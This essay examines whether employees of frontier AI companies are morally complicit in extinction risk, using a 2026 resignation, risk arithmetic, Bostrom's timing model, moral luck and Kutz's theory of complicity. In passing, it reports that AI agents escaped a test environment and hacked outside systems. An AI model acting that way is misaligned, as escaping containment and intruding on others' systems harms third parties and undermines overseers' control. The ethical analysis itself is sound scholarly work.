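# Can employees of frontier AI companies be morally blamed? Complicity in harmful industries

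## The accusation and the terms needed to judge it

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable AI systems of their time. Many of their employees say that the systems they are building could one day kill everyone. Whether others can rightly blame them for that work is a question in applied ethics. People have asked similar questions about the sailors and clerks of the slave trade, tobacco chemists and the physicists who built the atomic bomb. Each case raises the question of how much responsibility someone bears for an industry's harm when they did only a small part of the work, usually within the law and sometimes with misgivings. Philosophers discuss such cases as complicity, the responsibility that comes from knowingly contributing to a wrong that others do, or from taking part in it with them.

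### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in a thread on X. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of data and gains much of its general ability. Pretraining is a plain example of capabilities work, which is meant to make AI systems more powerful, whereas safety work is meant to make them less dangerous.

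Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability, and it would be self-improving if AI systems did the research that produces their successors. He made a different charge against each employer. TechSpot quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but raced anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

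In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would cut corners later. He objected to the enterprise itself, not to a broken rule, and according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he left rather than contribute to it.

Coxon forfeited his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees must stay six months before their shares become theirs. He kept his equity in OpenAI. This matters because, as Huamani notes, sceptics have seen warnings of this kind as a way to make the companies' products look all-powerful. Someone who gives up his Anthropic shares is probably not trying to raise Anthropic's value. The forfeit is weaker evidence against the broader suspicion that he is promoting AI companies in general, since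 a public that believed AI was about to become all-powerful would value OpenAI more highly too.

Coxon ended the thread with questions to the researchers who remained, reproduced in Hajdari's *'A gamble with our lives'* (2026). He asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. When Anna Wang, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, posted that many of her peers shared his view, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) asked more bluntly whether she did not bear some "personal" responsibility for the mess.

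The reply that drew most attention came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his post in full. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman's *‘Gambling with our lives’* describes a follow-up in which he pointed to a risk report where Anthropic rates the danger from present AI as small. His warning was about systems that the companies have yet to build.

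Hubinger stayed in his job. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger paddo (2026) concluded in *I Agree With Jacob* that the dispute had never been about the danger. That is largely right, but those who left and those who stayed may still disagree about facts as well as moral principles, such as what rival companies would do if Anthropic stopped, or how much a safety researcher can achieve from inside. Coxon and Hubinger also did different work. Coxon had made models more capable, while Hubinger's job is to find out how to control them.

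### The accusation in four premises

In its strongest form, the case against the employees runs as follows.

1. The work risks catastrophe. By building ever more capable AI, frontier AI companies create a real chance that most or all people will die, or will lose control of their future for good.
2. Imposing that risk is wrong. Nobody may expose billions of people to such a chance without their consent, whatever benefits the technology may bring.
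3. Employees knowingly contribute. They do the research, the engineering and the selling that the companies depend on, and they know what it may lead to.
4. They have no adequate excuse. They have rare skills and other offers, and they are free to leave.

If all this is true, the employees are blameworthy.

Hubinger's figure is weaker evidence of the risk than its fame suggests, because it is one man's estimate of an unprecedented event. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that plenty of serious researchers put the chance far lower, some at effectively zero. The evidence for less extreme failures is firmer. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. These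 incidents prove that developers can temporarily lose control of a model, but fall far short of proving that a model could kill everyone.

Another problem for an accuser is that Hubinger was estimating the total chance of extinction from AI, from any source. A company is responsible for something closer to the difference between the chance of extinction with the company in the race and the chance without it. If the total is 10%, and would be 9.5% had Anthropic never existed, then Anthropic adds half a percentage point, or 40 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. If the total would instead be 12% without Anthropic, because less careful rivals would lead the field, then the company saves 160 million lives in expectation. Nobody knows which of these made-up figures is closer to the truth, and much of the disagreement between Anthropic's defenders and its critics is about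 whether the company raises or lowers the risk.

Even a settled answer would leave open whether imposing the risk is wrong, and some severe critics are unsure. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life if one can do it more safely than the competition. He is confident only that anyone who takes on the task must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to call for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, makes the related point that the company can be the best of the available options and still fall short of what the situation demands. So the question of whether building frontier AI is wrong at all comes before any question about the staff.

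The claim that employees knowingly contribute combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first, that employees contribute, depends on what a person has to do to count as an accomplice, whether a share of one in several thousand amounts to anything, and whether it matters that someone else would take the job. The second, that they do so knowingly, depends on what they believe about the danger and whether those who believe little about it have deliberately avoided learning more.

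The argument also has a gap, because a company's acting wrongly does not imply that everyone who contributes acts wrongly. A doctor at the ringside of an illegal boxing match helps the match go ahead, and perhaps makes the organisers bolder. But she may also save a boxer's life, and many people would think she is right to be there. Safety researchers at frontier AI companies often see their position as similar to hers. The accuser must therefore show, for each kind of work, that nothing justifies the individual's contribution.

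Employees might offer the excuse that they did not understand the danger, that they could not afford to leave, or that the company made the decisions, not them. The last excuse raises the question of how a company's guilt relates to that of its members. Even if every excuse fails, we still have to ask who is in a position to blame the employees and whether blaming them would do any good.

People who think the danger is imaginary can still have grounds for blame. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away, yet Newport still finds the statements of September 2026 shocking. Suppose a dinner host serves a guest a dish that he believes contains peanuts, knowing that she has a severe allergy. The cook has left the peanuts out, and the guest is fine, but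 she still has good reason to be furious because the host was willing to gamble with her life. In the same way, a sceptic can blame people who believe they are running a 10% risk of killing everyone and go ahead. This complaint does not apply to employees who share the sceptic's low estimate.

### Who the employees are

The word "employees" covers people with very different jobs. Pretraining researchers such as Coxon design and test the methods that make each model more capable than the last. Engineers build the software and run the computing clusters that both capabilities and safety work depend on. Safety researchers such as Hubinger look for dangerous behaviour in models and try to prevent it, though a model that follows instructions more reliably is also easier to sell. Policy staff write the companies' positions and talk to governments, and may push for strict rules or help to prevent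 them. Salespeople don't build models, but the revenue they bring in helps to pay for new ones. The companies also employ recruiters, accountants, lawyers, cooks and cleaners.

Almost nobody would consider the cleaner as complicit as the head of pretraining, but it is harder to explain why. The building could not run for long without cleaners, so being necessary to the work is not enough to make someone seriously complicit. Distance from the model doesn't settle the matter either, because a salesperson who closes a very large contract may do more to speed up the next training run than a junior researcher whose experiment fails.

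Frontier AI companies employ several thousand people. The software developer and blogger Willison reports that 1,324 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026. That figure is a minimum for the workforce, since it counts only those willing to sign. The signatories asked the US government to support a mechanism for deliberately pacing AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). They came from several companies and included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the list mixes people who decide a company's direction with people who have no say in it. People also move between employers. Wang worked at Google DeepMind before she joined Anthropic, and Coxon had come from OpenAI, so judging a person's career requires looking at more than the reputation of their latest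 company.

Many employees own shares in the company they work for. The day after Coxon left Anthropic, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. This gives employees with vested stock a financial reason to think well of their work, but it does not show that their opinion is false or insincere.

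### Wrong acts and blameworthy people

Suppose a traveller takes a black suitcase from an airport carousel, goes home and finds a stranger's clothes inside. Taking it was wrong, and he ought to return it and apologise. But if the case was identical to his own and someone had switched the name tags, he does not deserve blame. An act can be wrong without the person who did it being blameworthy, because to be blameworthy is to do wrong without an adequate excuse. Building frontier AI could therefore be gravely wrong even if some of the people who build it deserve little blame. Resigning also doesn't change whether a person's earlier work was wrong. If pretraining work at these companies is wrong, then Coxon's three years of it were wrong too, whatever credit he earns for stopping.

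People often confuse excuses with justifications. If a woman breaks a promise to meet a friend at the station because she stopped to help at a road accident, she has a justification, since breaking the promise was the right thing to do. If she misread the timetable, she has an excuse. She should have been there, but her friend will probably forgive her. An employee who says "I did not know how dangerous this was" is offering an excuse. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff reason that they must build the technology because others would do it less responsibly. This is an attempted justification, and if it succeeds, there is nothing to forgive. Coxon thought it should meet a very high standard. In a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2026), he wrote that a course like Anthropic's should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". The plea "It's happening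 anyway" could be either a justification or an excuse. It can mean that one person's work makes no difference and so does no wrong, or merely that it is hard to hold out when everyone else goes along.

Blame is also separate from legal liability. A man who repeats a friend's secret at a party deserves blame, though he has probably broken no law. A bakery may have to pay for a window that its delivery driver broke, even if the owner did nothing wrong. Gold and colleagues observe that US law has so far left AI companies largely to police themselves. An employee can therefore usually say truthfully that the work is legal. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would ban the development of superintelligent AI, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Congress has not passed it. If it did, the same work would become a crime, but it would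 be no more dangerous to everyone else than before. A moral judgment of the work has to rest mainly on that danger and on what people know about it.

The last distinction is between constraints and consequences. Suppose someone steals twenty dollars from a colleague's coat and gives it to a charity that will do far more good with the money. Judged by its consequences alone, the theft may be justified. Most people think it wrong anyway, because they accept a constraint, which is a moral rule that forbids an act even when the act would have the best results. AI safety writers call such a rule a "deontological bar", after deontology, the branch of ethics concerned with duties. On the usual understanding, a constraint binds a person even when breaking it would stop others from breaking it more often, so one may not steal from a colleague to prevent two thefts by somebody else. The strongest objection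 to the defence of safer building relies on a constraint. Showing that a careful company lowers the total risk answers a critic who counts consequences, but a critic who believes in a constraint against gambling with other people's lives can agree that the total risk is lower and still object. That critic then has to say how small a risk would be permissible, since people impose small risks of death on strangers every time they drive.

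### What blame requires

Philosophers usually name three conditions for blaming a person: control over the act, knowledge of what they were doing, and a faulty attitude towards the people it affected. The first two go back to Aristotle, who held that people act involuntarily when they act under force or from ignorance. The attitude condition explains why we resent someone who treads on our foot out of contempt more than someone who does it while running for a train. Some philosophers treat attitude as the basic condition and the other two as signs of it.

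AI researchers have no control over the race between companies, but they do control where they work. Coxon's departure proves that a pretraining researcher could leave, and it shows what he gave up to do so. Employees whose visas depend on the job, or who support a family on a clerk's salary, may be giving up much more relative to what they have. Because employees control only their own participation, they can be blamed for their own contribution, but it is more doubtful that they can be blamed for the whole catastrophe.

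If Coxon described the two companies accurately, the staff he met at Anthropic knew the stakes, so they cannot plead ignorance and need a justification. Those at OpenAI who had not taken in the stakes may have an excuse, but only if their ignorance is not their own fault. We blame culpably ignorant people partly for not knowing. For example, a driver who never has his brakes checked is not excused for a crash because he didn't know they were worn.

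Attitude is the hardest of the three for an outsider to establish. Answering the charge of marketing, Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of everyone's survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo wondered whether they would still say so once the company had sold its shares to the public. Fear for other people counts against a charge of indifference, but it counts for less when it never changes what a person does. A driver who speeds through a village is reckless even if he is terrified of hitting a child.

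All three conditions come in degrees, and so does blame. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who answered Coxon, wrote that concern about extinction generally rises with seniority. Senior people also tend to have more say over what a company does and more savings to live on if they leave. If the accusation holds against anyone, the people who run the companies and lead their research should therefore bear the most blame, and junior and support staff the least.

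## Whether building frontier AI is wrong in the first place

Complicity requires a principal wrong, meaning a wrong that another person or a group commits and that the accomplice helps along. Someone who lends a burglar a ladder shares in the burglary, but there is no wrong to share in if the borrower is a window cleaner. Likewise, if frontier AI companies do nothing wrong by building ever more capable systems, their employees are not complicit, however much they contribute.

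If building frontier AI is wrong, the most likely reason is the risk it creates. Many employees respond that rivals would build the same systems anyway, but a company needs that defense only if building them would otherwise be wrong.

### When people may put strangers at risk

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, but the man has still done something terrible. A simple principle seems to explain why: nobody may impose a risk of death on people who have not consented to it.

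This principle forbids too much. Road traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and anyone who drives to the shops puts pedestrians at some risk without their agreement. The principle would also rule out flying an airliner over a town. Since almost nobody thinks either is wrong, the accuser has to say how building frontier AI differs from driving.

One difference is the size of the risk. Slightly more than one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive, so a five-mile trip has less than a one in ten million chance of killing anybody. Precaution matters too. A drunk driver will also very probably get home without killing anyone, but we still blame him because he has made the trip far more dangerous than it needed to be.

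The people who bear the risks of traffic also benefit from it. Even a pedestrian who never drives eats food that came by lorry, and may one day need an ambulance. She probably gains more from having roads than she loses, which helps drivers justify the risk to her. Nobody asks her consent to each trip, but elected governments set speed limits and license drivers, and she can help vote those governments out. When a risk falls on a whole population, a fair public decision of this kind has to replace individual consent, since otherwise any one pedestrian could veto all traffic.

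Governments hold aviation and nuclear power to stricter standards, because one accident can kill many people at once. Aviation regulators require any failure that would bring down an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Since 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal has been that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident, or roughly one in two million a year. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade comes to about 1% a year, which is 20,000 times as high.

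Even a much smaller risk would raise the question of who had agreed to it. Nuclear accidents mostly hurt people nearby, and computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that this local harm produced a powerful backlash in many countries, which severely limited the industry. People living near a planned reactor could object, and often won. A farmer in Malawi faces the same risk of extinction as an engineer in San Francisco, but has no vote in the countries where the leading companies work. The engineer's vote has also done little so far, because the companies largely regulate themselves.

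On precaution, Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence counts against the company. Regulators would not let a plane take off without a plan for landing. The companies can reply that nobody has built a superintelligence yet and that they may find a plan in time. That is a fair reply from a company that would really stop if it found no plan.

### What a 10% risk amounts to

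People usually compare risks of different sizes by their expected deaths, which are the chance of a disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a 10% chance of killing all of them is 820 million expected deaths. The last column below also counts the people who would be born over the next thousand years if births continued at about 130 million a year.

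| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive now | Expected lives lost, counting the next 1,000 years of births |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 820 million | 13.8 billion |
| 1% | 82 million | 1.38 billion |
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 138 million |

A 0.1% chance of human extinction amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths, about the population of New York City, yet people who give that estimate often speak as if they had dismissed the danger. Even a yearly chance of about one in 7,000 would mean as many expected deaths as the world's roads cause each year. So a company can't excuse itself merely by showing that catastrophe is unlikely.

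The arithmetic does become less reliable as the chance gets smaller. Engineers know how often aircraft parts fail because they have tested thousands of them, but nobody has such records for the end of the world. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% could probably not explain why it isn't 0.001%, which would cut the expected deaths a hundredfold. The total for AI also overstates what any one company adds, for the same reasons that applied to Hubinger's estimate.

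People disagree about whether the last column belongs in the table. On a person-affecting view, morality is about the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway, and somebody who is never born has lost nothing. On an impersonal view, the loss of all future generations is a large part of what makes extinction so bad, perhaps the largest. The thousand-year cutoff is also arbitrary, since a typical mammal species lasts around a million years. Anyone who accepts the impersonal view will therefore find even very small risks of extinction hard to justify.

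### Bostrom's case for accepting the risk

The companies' defenders argue that the benefits could be just as vast. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 458* that it would be "hubris or insanity" to think the technology carries no risk, but that it is also among the best ways for humanity to advance.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people take AI risk seriously, has turned this thought into a model. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of ageing and disease, and a superintelligence might find cures for both. At that rate, about 820 million people, a tenth of the world's population,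 die every thirteen years. If superintelligence would end most deaths, a thirteen-year delay could cause about as many deaths as a 10% chance of extinction would on average.

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that without it, people have 40 years left to live on average. With it, he assumes that everyone's yearly risk of death would be that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, that is, when *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on how much life the technology would add. If it raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

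Comparing now with never leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. In Bostrom's timing model, each year of safety research shrinks the risk by a fixed proportion, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

where *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months, and with a 50% risk it is 9.4 years.

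If the formula starts from Hubinger's 10% risk and research cuts that risk by a tenth in a year, waiting a year lowers it to 9%. But in the model 2.5% of people die in the meantime, so waiting does more harm than good. Waiting is worthwhile only if research can cut the risk by more than about 20% a year. If research could halve the risk every year, the best delay would be around nineteen months.

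The model probably overstates the harm of waiting, though. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the population a year. Most people can wait a few years quite safely. With the real death rate in the formula, waiting is worthwhile when the risk is 10% and research cuts it by more than about 6% a year. The results also depend on how much people value the distant future. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 50% risk that research cannot reduce is worth taking at once if every year of life counts equally, but never worth taking if each year counts for 3% less than the one before.

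Bostrom's practical advice is milder than one might expect from the 97% figure. He would move quickly towards systems that could become superintelligent, then pause for months or a few years before using them fully, because researchers learn fastest about safety when they have the real system to study. He also says a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The analysis considers only the person-affecting view, which he would not endorse all things considered, according to a reply that appears to be his in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

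For the question of blame, the main problem with Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to an operation is that a heart patient decides for herself. An AI company is more like a surgeon who operates on the whole town because the average resident would live longer, even though the healthy children would do better to wait for a safer method. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and the well, and he argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours speed. That helps to show who would benefit, but it doesn't give a private company the authority to choose for them. Some older people also don't want the operation. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that it is abhorrent to argue for faster AI development in present circumstances.

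A launch could also raise the average lifespan while killing most people. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill, instead of the chance that it kills everyone. On this reading, the simple model would favour a launch certain to kill 96% of people, as long as the remaining 4% lived for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that calculation as a justification for being killed, though Bostrom does add concerns about distribution later in the paper.

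The case for delay is much stronger if future generations count. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. Delay is still risky on this view, because war, disease or some other technology might destroy humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed those dangers against the danger from AI and was surprised how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. Binder also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk than is good for humanity, which is a reason not to let the people most eager for the cure decide the timing.

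Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, reached a harsher conclusion than Bostrom in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He holds that medical, economic and similar benefits do not currently justify anyone in developing superintelligence, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. In a footnote he adds that even an entirely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years while safety research advances.

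Carlsmith disagrees with Bostrom less than that footnote suggests. Bostrom's own table gives a best delay of 2.6 years if the risk is 20% and research can halve it each year. The two differ mainly over how fast research can reduce the danger, which nobody has measured, and how much future generations count. Carlsmith's argument seems stronger, because the case for speed works only if waiting would achieve little, and the companies know so little about aligning superintelligence that they should expect to learn a good deal from a few more years. If the danger is anywhere near 10%, the benefits alone don't make it right to press ahead now. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification left is that someone else would build superintelligence anyway.

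### If the danger is small

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the danger that the argument depends on. They expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, and people to remain in control of important decisions. They consider a catastrophe from misaligned AI to be the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that if a robot sent to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" broke traffic laws or stole, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something more consequential. They also treat deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, which developers can study with the help of other AI systems.

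Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true size might be zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and better measurements resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes largely from how events will unfold.

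The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that the companies are blameless. Suppose a man finds an old revolver, doesn't check whether it is loaded, and fires it at his neighbour. The true chance of a bullet was either zero or one, and he could have found out by looking, which makes his conduct worse. Blame depends on how likely the harm was on the evidence he had and on whether he could have got better evidence before he acted. So Narayanan and Kapoor can clear the companies only if the evidence makes catastrophe very improbable, and calling the risk speculative doesn't establish that.

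Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how companies learn is better evidence for their side. They point to self-driving cars, where regulators and customers punished carelessness, and the cautious Waymo outlasted the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its licence. But companies can only learn this way if someone survives the accident. The escape of agents from an OpenAI test in July 2026 is consistent with both sides' views. Developers discovered the failure and could respond to it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but only after the agents had hacked another company's systems.

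Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have since stressed, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In May 2026, they argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that governments need an unusually strong justification to restrict AI companies over harms that have not yet happened. They prefer to build resilience by strengthening society's defences against misuse. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference that he was not losing sleep over AI that improves itself. He added that his framework holds unless or until there is a "discontinuity", which is what people like Hubinger fear. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, rejects most of their position, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control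 it safely without aligning it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts don't help employees who share Hubinger's estimate, because a colleague's optimism can't justify a risk that those employees think is large.

### What remains without extinction

Some of the AI industry's harshest critics think talk of extinction serves the industry. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls it a story that the industry has imposed. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that it distracts from data centres and the use of AI in war while executives grow rich. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill others. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in Current Affairs, argues that the likelihood of extinction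 makes little difference, because AI clearly risks other catastrophes and private companies should not have so much power over the future.

If these critics are right, the single accusation should be split into many smaller ones, each judged separately. A company whose data centre raises a nearby town's electricity bills can pay compensation, and the town council may be able to refuse permission for the data centre. People whom an army targets using AI get no benefit, no vote and often no compensation. Workers who lose their jobs to AI fall somewhere in between, depending on whether anyone shares the gains with them.

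Often somebody other than the AI company commits the principal wrong, such as a government that spies on its citizens. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that restrictions on AI companies burden firms that are not directly responsible for what malicious users do. This is a good defence where the company can't tell what users are doing. When a model writes a persuasive email, for example, there is usually no way to tell whether it is for advertising or for fraud. The defence is much weaker for a company that signs a contract with a security agency it knows to be abusive. The salesperson who negotiates that contract is more to blame than a pretraining researcher, although the researcher would be among the company's most complicit employees on the extinction argument.

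Cal Newport's complaint lies between the two kinds. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can create superintelligence. He worries about the attempt, because the companies give hacking tools to AI agents and let them run for days with little supervision. In his essay on Anthropic, he claims that they could stop this with almost no effect on their expected revenue. He may be too confident, since customers will pay for agents that need little supervision. But if he is right, the companies fail the test of precaution as the drunk driver does, by running a risk they could easily avoid.

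### Blame before a catastrophe, or without one

AI has not killed everyone and may never do so, which raises the question of whether people can deserve blame for a disaster that hasn't happened. This question is part of a problem that Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named "moral luck" in two 1976 papers. In one of Nagel's cases, a drunk driver swerves onto the pavement. Most people will blame him far more if he kills a pedestrian than if the pavement is empty, though he drove just as recklessly either way and had no control over whether anyone was there.

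The puzzle is easier if we separate blame for the risk from blame for the outcome. Both versions of the driver deserve the same blame for driving drunk. Only one caused a death, and philosophers disagree about whether this makes him a worse person or just gives him more to make amends for. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that no bystander feels, which Williams called agent-regret, and we would think less of him if he shrugged the death off. He owes the parents something even though he doesn't deserve blame.

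Employees of frontier AI companies can therefore deserve blame today, but only for their part in the risk, not yet for any deaths. If AI killed a million people, the survivors could hold them responsible for those deaths too. But nobody would be left to blame them if it killed everyone, so anyone who wants to blame people for risking extinction has to do it beforehand.

If no catastrophe ever comes, how we should judge employees will depend on why. If the danger was real and humanity got lucky, those who wrongly ran the risk are like a drunk driver who gets home safely. If the evidence never supported much fear, employees who judged the risk tiny did nothing wrong in this respect. But those who believed the risk was 10% and went ahead without a justification would be like a dinner host who serves an allergic guest a dish he mistakenly believes contains peanuts.

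Luck also affects who faces the choice. Nagel's extreme example is an officer in a Nazi concentration camp who might have led a quiet, harmless life if he had moved to Argentina before the Nazis took power. A gifted programmer who graduated in 1996 probably never had to decide whether to help build superintelligence. The fact that she didn't help build it tells us little about her character, but it doesn't excuse the people who did have to decide.

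Success might not justify building frontier AI, though defenders may hope it will. Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. He can't know in advance whether he has the talent, and Williams thought that only becoming a great painter could justify his choice. An AI company that cures cancer and ageing might seem to have justified its gamble in the same way. But Williams also thought that even a successful painter might be unable to justify himself to the family he left, and a company would have to answer to billions of people. Only survivors can look back on a gamble with extinction, and their survival wouldn't show that the risk had been small. Even if it was 10%, as Hubinger feared, there was a 90% chance that they would survive and see a technology that worked.

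## What makes someone complicit, and to what degree

If racing to build superintelligence is wrong because of the danger, then the executives who chose to race have done wrong. It is less clear what connects that wrong to an engineer who tests training code, or to the cook who makes her lunch. Some philosophers base complicity on what a person intends, some on what she helps to cause, and others on what she knows or the role she holds. They agree that the getaway driver in a bank robbery is complicit, but they disagree about many employees of large companies.

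### Taking part without making a difference

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) opens with a list of ordinary ways people are connected to harm, such as helping to design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerously defective fuel system. Kutz's main example is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a blog post about a talk he gave, about 1,000 planes and 8,000 crewmen took part, and the firestorm killed about 35,000 civilians. (German historians have since put the number at 25,000 at most.) If one plane had stayed home, just as many people would have died. Each crewman could therefore truthfully say that he made no difference, but Kutz thinks each is accountable anyway.

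His explanation is that each crewman had a participatory intention, meaning an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. If two friends plan a picnic and one buys the wine while the other buys the cheese, each purchase makes sense only because of the picnic, and either friend can say "we had a picnic". Similarly, a bombardier can say "we burned Dresden". Kutz builds his Complicity Principle on this idea, and Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018) quotes it. Under this principle, people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in the wrong those others do or the harm they cause. They are accountable for what the group does together, "independently of the actual difference I make".

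The principle sets only a threshold for accountability. In the chapter *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz says that intentional participants are accountable in some form, and that the form depends on their relationship to the victims and to everyone else. The blogger would not accuse a Dresden crewman of homicide, but would expect him to feel regret and examine himself, and perhaps to support peace with Germany after the war.

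Employees accused of complicity often reply that they only do their own small job. Kutz discusses an engineer who designs control modules and has reason to believe that his company also puts them into land mines. Kutz thinks the engineer is complicit because he keeps working with the company, even if he is sceptical of its aims. Kutz also discusses Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory. The US Defense Department pays for her research and will probably use it in weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz answers that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project.

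This helps explain why a cook at an AI company seems so much less complicit than a researcher, even though the company needs both. People need to eat no matter what they are building, so the cook's work makes sense without superintelligence, as does the cleaner's. But nobody would spend months working out how to train a larger model except as part of an effort to build one. A recruiter who hires only pretraining researchers is closer to the researchers than to the cook, although she may never have written any code.

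One objection to Kutz is that his principle spreads accountability too widely. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, imagines a man called Manu who shouts at picnickers and spits in their salad to clear a park so that his workmates can play rugby there. Because Manu acts for the sake of the game, Kutz's account seems to make all the players accountable for the spitting. By the same reasoning, if a salesperson at OpenAI lied to a customer to raise money for the next model, every researcher working on that model would be accountable for the lie. The objection is a reason to narrow Kutz's principle rather than abandon it, since he could hold members accountable only for what the group does, and not for everything each member does on its behalf.

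### Roles that an organisation makes impossible

Pauer-Studer has a different objection to Kutz's claim that Miriam's excuse is not psychologically sustainable: some people deceive themselves so well that they can sustain almost any excuse. Pauer-Studer therefore looks for a fault in the excuse itself. Every professional role has a standard for doing the job well. A basketball player tries to win within the rules, for example, and a judge tries to do justice. Nobody can reject a role's defining rules or its standard and still claim to hold that role. Nor can someone coherently claim the role in an institution that makes the standard impossible to meet.

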